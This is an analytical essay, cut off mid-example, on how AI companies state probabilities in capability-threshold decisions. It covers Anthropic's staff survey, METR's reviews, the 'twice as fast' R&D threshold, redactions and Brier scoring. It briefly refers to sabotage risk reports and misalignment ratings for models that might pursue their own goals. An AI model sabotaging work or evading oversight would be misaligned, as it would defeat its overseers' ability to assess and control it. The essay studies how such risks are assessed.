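In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, then both at Harvard, argue that this confusion arises because analysts often try to eliminate uncertainty when they should assess it. Analysts looking for the one right answer tend to treat "I have good evidence for this" and "this is probably true" as the same thing. If they describe the uncertainty instead, they can be highly confident that the chance of something is 30%.

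Friedman and Zeckhauser's main example is the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Its opening pages correctly explain the difference between likelihood and confidence, but its key judgements use the word "confidence" 19 times to convey likelihood and never give both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same claim. For example, the estimate judged that Iran was "unlikely" to be able to make enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that this could mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, and that either figure could come with high or low confidence. A president might respond differently to each of these four combinations.

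They also examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 of them (4%) expressed any probability in numbers, and 200 (53%) discussed a single possibility without explaining the alternatives. Just one, on the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes.

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose listing the possibilities, giving each a numerical probability, and stating separately how reliable those numbers are and why. An analyst can then write "about 40%" and add that the figure is partly guesswork. They argue that this addresses the concern that leads many analysts to avoid numbers, which is that they seem falsely precise. They suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, with finer steps for small ones.

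They also give confidence a practical meaning. Low confidence implies that new evidence could change the estimate a lot, so it may be worth waiting for more, whereas high confidence implies that waiting will probably not help. This would help an AI company decide whether to delay a release for another month of testing.

Friedman and Zeckhauser show that old estimates were unclear, but they did not test whether officials make better decisions when they receive numbers. Their collection of estimates also ends 13 years before ICD 203, though the CIA's 2025 statement on COVID-19 shows that estimates can still be unclear under that directive.

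### GPT-5.3-Codex in three statements

OpenAI could have announced the February determination in the form below. It published no probability, so the percentages here are invented.

1. There is about a 40% chance that GPT-5.3-Codex is over our High threshold for cybersecurity.
2. Our confidence in that figure is low. The model passed all three of our tests, but none of them used a hardened and monitored target, and the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. A more realistic test could move the figure below 10% or above 80%.
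3. We will apply the High safeguards anyway, because leaving them off a model that needs them would be much worse than putting them on one that does not. We would do the same at any likelihood above 10%.

Security researchers could challenge the first statement with evidence about what the model can do. OpenAI could use the second to decide which test to run next. A board member or regulator could dispute the third without knowing anything about hacking, since it is about how much risk to accept.

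The 40% figure would still depend on how the assessor interprets the threshold. Two assessors who agreed completely about the model's abilities might give 20% and 60% because they had different ideas of a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI would have to define the phrase before anyone could compare the two estimates.

The same format would have changed the argument with the Midas Project. OpenAI would have had to estimate the chance that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and its confidence in that estimate would have been low because it had no robust test for autonomy. It would then have had to explain why it required safeguards when it could not rule out hacking ability but did not require them when it could not rule out autonomy.

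## A survey of 16 Anthropic staff: putting numbers on likelihood

OpenAI published no probability for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff a question that included a percentage, and relied mainly on their answers in deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a capability threshold.

The threshold, AI R&D-4, covers a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic worries about this ability because AI that does AI research could speed up progress until the company's ways of assessing risk no longer work. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to identify the main dangers of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it has dealt with them.

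### How the tests ran out

Anthropic had built a series of research tasks as rule-out tests for this threshold. The table gives some of the results from the system card.

| Task | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best with standard tools, 427 with experimental ones |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
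| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler, complex test cases | 90% | 65.8% |
| Small research projects like Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.61 |

The model passed most of these tests. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the last one. Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the cut-off on a set of hard programming problems, but Anthropic had designed that test for a lower level of ability, and the company says it already meets the requirements for that level.

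When a model passes a rule-out test, the test can no longer rule out the capability, but the pass doesn't prove that the model has it. The tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas a researcher's job involves weeks of vague problems and changing priorities. Anthropic therefore called its tests saturated, meaning models now score too high for the results to be useful, and said it would probably stop using them.

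The remaining evidence was the survey and a preliminary look at how staff used the model. Anthropic found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It still described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it wrote a sabotage risk report as though the model might have crossed it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not get the right answer for a later model.

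### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. This one included people in general research and infrastructure roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

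Anthropic set no cut-off in advance. It expected a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of the company's teams.

At first, 11 people answered that replacement was unlikely within three months, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said it was unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

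Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the follow-up, but it could only move the result in one direction. If five people misread the question, some of the other 11, whom Anthropic does not report asking, may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one.

The bigger problem is that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 45% had to tick the same box. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, close to a coin toss, Anthropic could still have reported the same 0 out of 16.

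The first answers were only slightly more informative. If "likely" means at least 50% and "already possible" means 100%, the average probability behind those answers could be anywhere from about 22% to 66%.

### METR's two reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's use of the survey in the February risk report and published its findings in May 2026. It wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some other unpublished evidence.

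The corrections mattered because one of the five people never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after follow-up, and that one did not say. The risk report also dropped the word "modest" from the survey's description of the scaffolding improvements, which slightly overstated what the staff had ruled out.

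In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR scored each of Anthropic's main claims separately for analytical rigour and adequacy of information. These are the review's most important scores.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
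| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not scored | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted the first and last claims but not the step between them. A model that carried out every experiment while people chose the direction would not have fully automated research, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would come first.

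METR mainly objected that the survey's lowest answer covered too wide a range, but it also criticized the wording. Staff read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level out or in, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered it plausible that this wording nudged people towards a low answer. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, but pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

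METR also doubted that people can judge this kind of thing well. In a trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The Anthropic staff had a harder task, because they had to guess what a new model might do with tools that nobody had built.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion without this outside evidence. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model.

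This makes the scores look more favorable than the review. METR gives its worst score, "critical", only to a problem serious enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. It had other reasons to agree, so it gave no critical scores. A reader who looked only at the table could miss how little METR thought the survey had shown.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model and in what form. It wanted the survey to offer either a much lower minimum answer, such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a blank where people could enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on research, as earlier signs of acceleration.

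Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the reviews, but it did not do so and removed nothing from them. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

### "Serious possibility"

Anthropic could have offered its staff only words, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but intelligence agencies learned early that people can read very different odds into the same phrase. In 1951 the CIA's Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked him what the phrase meant, Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

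Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

Later experiments found the same problem among ordinary readers, and official definitions only partly solved it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the seven-band scale in ICD 203 on 924 people. Without a guide to the scale, people's readings matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Letting people open the full table in another window made little difference. The match improved substantially only when the range appeared in brackets beside the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", which raised it to 66%.

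People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a more severe outcome, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011). An AI company that calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore alarm some readers more than it intends.

### Low, very low and somewhat low

Anthropic's February risk report shows how loosely even careful writers use such words. In the section on automated research, Anthropic calls the risk "low" in one place and "very low" two pages later. It also says its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. That is a good reason to publish a range, but Anthropic gave neither a range nor the individual estimates. It could also have given a numerical example for "very low", as it did elsewhere in the report for "a very large increase" in the chance of a catastrophe. A footnote there gives the example of a relative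 increase of 50% or more.

The August report uses a finer set of terms, including "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", but does not make clear where one ends and the next begins. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". If both ratings fit the same evidence, a reader can tell that Anthropic has become more worried but not by how much.

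Adopting the official scale in ICD 203 would not fix this. It defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, and Anthropic surely doesn't mean that its models have up to a one-in-five chance of contributing to a global catastrophe.

Vague words cause the most confusion when an argument has several steps. A LessWrong essay, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, treats the August argument as a sum of several kinds of risk, each a product of three factors. It labels the factors with terms such as "high", "somewhat low", "low" and "very low", and marks one as not mentioned. Suppose a risk needs three things to go wrong, and the chance of each, given the ones before it, is "low". If "low" means 5%, the chance of all three is about 1 in 8,000. If it means 30%, the chance is about 1 in 37. Two readers could accept every step and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of more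 than 200.

### Are the numbers any good?

Many experts dislike giving percentages because the numbers look more exact than the evidence allows. A researcher who writes that there is a 7% chance of Opus 4.6 replacing a colleague has not measured anything, but a board member may mistake the figure for a test result.

Part of the reply is that "unlikely" rests on the same guess as a number would, but hides it. Numbers can also be imprecise when necessary, like the survey's "<50%". Staff could answer "5–20%", round to the nearest five points, or add that their confidence is low, as Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed.

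There is also evidence that people's finer distinctions between probabilities contain information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them into broad bands like those that analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, including when the bands were the seven in ICD 203. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not depend on very high or very low probabilities, or on questions about the near future.

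Professional analysts can also put sensible numbers on difficult questions. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts' calibration was very good, meaning that the probabilities they gave closely matched how often the events happened. They were also very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was too little confidence. Events they called 80% likely, for instance, tended to happen more than 80% of the time.

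These results only partly apply to Anthropic's staff. The analysts were professional forecasters, and questions about world politics, such as whether a government will fall by June, usually have clear answers. Nobody has published a similar record for AI researchers judging their own company's models. The programmers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their own work even after finishing it, which suggests that Anthropic's staff may also misjudge what its models can do.

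The objection about false precision is also partly right, but it applies to people who produce estimates rather than those who receive them. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser ran experiments with national security professionals for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals produced estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. Anthropic would therefore need to find out which of its staff estimate well, which it can only do if they give answers that someone can later score.

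### Marking the answers

The usual way to mark a forecast is the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. One judges a forecaster by their average score over many forecasts.

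Imagine three employees who assess ten models, one of which turns out to cross the threshold. Each gives every model the same probability.

| Answer for all ten models | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.090 |
| 45% | 0.213 |

On Anthropic's form, all three employees would have ticked "unlikely" ten times, so their answers would have been identical. With numbers, the employee who always said 45% scores much worse than the other two. A fourth employee who gave 60% to the model that crossed the threshold and 5% to the rest would score 0.018, far better than anyone in the table, because they distinguished that model from the others.

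The score also rewards honesty, which matters when the people answering work for the company that wants to release the model. Suppose that someone believes the chance is 20% but thinks 5% would be more welcome. By their own beliefs, they should expect a score of 0.160 if they write 20%:

0.2 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.160

If they write 5%, they should expect a worse score, about 0.183. Any other figure they don't believe would also worsen their expected score. This incentive to write what they believe is weak if nobody looks at the scores, or if a manager cares more about the launch than about a staff member's record.

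Ten models are too few to distinguish good judges from lucky ones. If none of the ten had crossed the threshold, the employee who always said 2% would have scored better than the one who always said 10%. A company would need dozens of smaller questions to learn much about any employee's judgment.

Such a survey would also need questions whose answers can be checked. Nobody is likely to find out whether three more months of work on tools could have made Opus 4.6 a replacement for a researcher, because Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, by April. A better question would ask for the probability that the model will complete at least seven of ten specified week-long tasks by a given date, to the standard expected of a new employee. An engineer could settle that by running the model. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can't be checked this way, because that would require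 data on actual catastrophes. But much of the argument for calling that chance "very low" consists of smaller claims about what a model can do, which can be tested.

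## Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold: what a number settles

In February 2026, Anthropic asked its staff whether a model could soon replace a junior researcher. Under the policy it adopted in July, it must instead determine whether AI is improving twice as fast as it would if AI were not doing much of the research. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. A factor of 2 is far less open to interpretation than "meaningful", but people who had seen much of the same evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it.

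### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic wants to know when AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. In principle, the threshold applies to any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because faster progress there could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

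Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, contains two routes to the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to meet three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the comparison rate.
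- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Anthropic has to work out two figures and use the higher one as the comparison rate. The first is its estimate of how fast AI would be progressing without a significant contribution from AI. The second is the fastest progress it has seen without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models.

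The second route covers the case in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February argument for missing this case. If Anthropic meets the threshold by either route, it plans to fund ambitious security research and log all critical AI development work. AI would search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

Anthropic defines a doubling as making two years' worth of progress, at the comparison rate, in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

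In practice, this is very different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did, and calls that almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output, although others at METR disagreed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast.

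The figures differ so much partly because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. The definition excludes both the 8 and the 12. Without a definition, Anthropic could have picked whichever figure suited it.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its main products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators, measurements that tend to change before the final results do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic concluded it had not met the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

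METR also received a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was more open about how close its estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

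The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was still misleading, because a reader would naturally have assumed the figure was clearly below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

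METR published a second study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

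Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their METR colleague Ajeya Cotra read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and agrees that the pace had roughly doubled.

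Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to warn investors about serious risks. Anthropic revised the prospectus's passage on this threshold twice in about two weeks, and in between it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The table shows the changes Zinner found and the 2 November wording, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also quotes.

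| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in this way before, and its estimates and expectations suggested that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
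| 10 November | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic based the November determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who read Anthropic's safety publications but not its share filings could easily have missed the determination.

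The prospectus may also have affected the timing. A company about to launch a product has a commercial reason to find that its model is under a threshold, but in a prospectus it has a legal reason to disclose bad news early, since investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk it knew about. The sums were large, with the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, valuing the shares on offer at about $58 billion to $64 billion. None of this shows that Anthropic's lawyers prompted the determination, but the change from August may not purely reflect a change in the evidence.

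The system card and the prospectus can both be right, although they look contradictory. The card said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, which is the first route to the threshold. The second route concerns the pace across many models, which is not a property of any single model. Before 10 November, the prospectus included the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold". That sentence was about individual models, but Anthropic could also meet the threshold without designating any of them.

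### Which index?

Anthropic's policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming a way to measure them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 earlier in the autumn, in the system cards for two other models, and the figure reached 1.9 when METR added more of the company's unreleased models. He writes that one could argue from the released models alone that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

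When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear which figure is relevant, since "the pace of AI progress" could mean progress at Anthropic or across the whole industry. The ratio is just under the threshold on the first reading and well under it on the second.

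A more basic problem with any such index is that a ratio of growth rates is meaningful only if ten points represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Whether they do depends on assumptions about how hard the test tasks are and how their difficulty is distributed. METR tried other assumptions, most of which it thought fit the data about equally well, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

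### Compared with when?

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 as the comparison period. Version 3.4 instead uses the fastest progress made without significant help from AI over at least three model generations, but it does not specify the years or define a generation.

Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points in 2023, 14 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The ratio for 2026 depends on which earlier years the company compares it with.

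| Comparison period | Average rise per year | 2026 rise divided by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 1.81 |
| 2024–2025 | 15 | 1.93 |
| 2023–2025 | 13.3 | 2.18 |
| 2023–2024 | 12 | 2.42 |

If the company released three generations of models in 2025 alone, its fastest earlier rate was 16 points a year and it is below the threshold. If three generations took three years, the average drops to 13.3 points a year and the company is over the threshold. The last row applies if three generations took two years and someone judges that AI was already contributing significantly in 2025, which excludes that year from the comparison. The measured ratio therefore depends on a judgment about what caused past progress, which is separate from the question of what is causing progress now.

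The real data have the same problem. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, found in an earlier analysis that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that, and dated the change to April 2024. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it leaves out nearly all of the slower years. A period starting in 2022 would probably have produced a ratio well above 2. METR's choice suits a policy that requires comparison with the *fastest* earlier progress. But METR also warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

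The ratio also depends on when the recent period starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump in scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in early 2026, gives a ratio of more than 4 if the recent period starts with Opus 4.6. That figure depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview, and the jump might not last if that model was simply unusually large.

### How much of it was AI?

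The policy requires only that it be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was a subjective estimate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

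In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI, though it believed AI had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. METR also thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In a second analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, seemed to have driven the earlier acceleration in 2024. So a new training technique had roughly the effect on the index that one might expect from automated research.

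There is also a tension in the wording, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose that the pace has exactly doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen only to 1.2 times its old level. The current pace compared with what Anthropic would expect *without* AI is then:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67

The policy requires double the expected rate as well as double the fastest observed one. On a literal reading, a company whose pace has doubled mostly because of AI may therefore still be below the threshold. On these assumptions, its pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old level to qualify. A reasonable objection is that this reading leaves little purpose for the condition about causes, which evidently allows other factors to contribute to the doubling. Anthropic may have meant to count such a company. Still, two careful assessors could accept all of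 METR's figures and reach opposite conclusions.

### Expecting and observing

Anthropic had a good reason to include the words "or expect". As it told investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Test scores show that progress has sped up only after the faster research has happened, so a company that waits for proof will put its safeguards in place late.

The number in the threshold is exact, but the determination depends on a forecast, and the policy does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must happen. A company that sees a 55% chance of a doubling within two years could say that it expects one, and so could a company that sees a 95% chance within three months. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

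A claim to have observed a doubling could also be disproved, for instance by new test scores that lower the ratio. An expected doubling without a date is much harder to disprove, because if progress has not doubled by next summer, Anthropic could say that it still expects the doubling.

### Information, judgement and the change of mind

ICD 203 requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements. Anthropic did this better in November than in August. In November it stated plainly that the determination rested on expectations and not on observations of current models. Many of the determinations in earlier sections were less clear about this.

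The August wording was weaker because "less than a factor of 2" looks like a measurement, when it was a central estimate close to the threshold with wide uncertainty. Anthropic could have written that its best estimate was just under 2 and that the true figure might be higher. It had written almost exactly that in the private version. By November, Anthropic evidently did not consider the 1.97 figure too sensitive to publish, since it had the right to redact METR's reports and the public can now read the figure. It may have judged the figure more sensitive in August.

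METR was more careful to separate estimates from guesses. It presented the 1.9 as an estimate from data, listed the choices that would change it, and labelled the 80% as its own guess.

A second standard in ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from an earlier one, and why. Anthropic had not met the threshold in August but had in November. New results since July may have persuaded it, or it may have started to give more weight to forecasts. METR's criticism may have played a part, since METR published it five days before the second amendment. A change in the policy can't be the reason, because the policy already included the words "or expect" when Anthropic published the August report.

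The amendment of 2 November makes the change harder to follow. In it, Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models suggested it might imminently meet the threshold. But under the policy, expecting a doubling is one way to meet the condition on pace. Eight days later, Anthropic cited its expectations for future models as part of its basis for deciding that it had met the threshold. It may have become more certain in between, and readers could tell if it had given a probability on both dates, say 45% and then 70%.

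A prospectus is a poor place for a detailed technical explanation, and Anthropic has done better elsewhere. The August report's table of contents lists a section on how the threshold had changed since the previous report. Anthropic also told investors that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow, and it promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. As of early December, no such report appears to be public.

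### What Anthropic removed

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the confidential details it removed might help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

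The stated reason deserves some weight, because if the danger is that AI research will move too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could increase that danger. But the same details are commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's lead. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

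METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes forecasts of how future models will score, which are the kind of evidence the November determination depends on. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Outsiders can therefore read METR's estimates from the index and argue about the comparison period, but they cannot check whether the forecasts justify the determination or how METR weighed AI against the other causes.

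METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would have let more people join the disagreement but would not have ended it.

Tests of released models cannot fill this gap, because Anthropic's determination concerns models the public has not seen, some of which may not exist yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations of public models and concludes that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

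Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot meaningfully assess its conclusions. Reviewers then see nearly everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the AI-research threshold. It has now concluded that the threshold has been met, but not by its newest released model, which leaves it unclear whether any model counts. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic plans outside review of its reports once it reaches this threshold, so skipping one would be hard to justify. Still, that is a plan, and a full review is required only if a model fits the definition.

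## A worked determination with invented figures

Outsiders could not reconstruct Anthropic's November determination because it depended on unpublished forecasts and an unnamed comparison period. Readers can redo the determination below from start to finish. The company, model, trial, experts and costs are invented, but the formulas and the published studies are real.

### The threshold

A model meets the company's threshold if people with basic biology training succeed at a set of harmless stand-in laboratory tasks at least twice as often with the model as with the internet and no AI.

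This baseline stays nearly fixed as rival chatbots improve, and a company can reproduce it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the network and the participants' devices. Only 4 of the 76 people in their internet group later reported using AI, and only occasionally.

The company also has to decide in advance who counts as a success. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not finishing. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for producing the harmless virus to a fifth of its original level, but they disclosed the change and made it before the analysts knew who had used AI. An auditor could accept a change like that, but would have very little reason to accept one made after seeing the results.

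"Twice as often" refers to the ratio of the two success rates, not to the odds ratio that Zhang and colleagues reported. No model can double the success rate if more than half of the people succeed without it, so the company chooses tasks that about one person in five can do unaided.

Few real thresholds are this specific. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain. Of the company thresholds for cyberattacks it lists, the one from the AI developer Magic has the most numbers. Part of it describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science student, three months and $1 million of computing power. But Magic gives no figure for the "substantial chance" this attacker must have of breaking critical infrastructure.

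### From 14 and 8 to a probability

The company randomly assigns 80 people to two groups of 40. With the model, 14 succeed (35%). Without it, 8 do (20%).

35% ÷ 20% = 1.75

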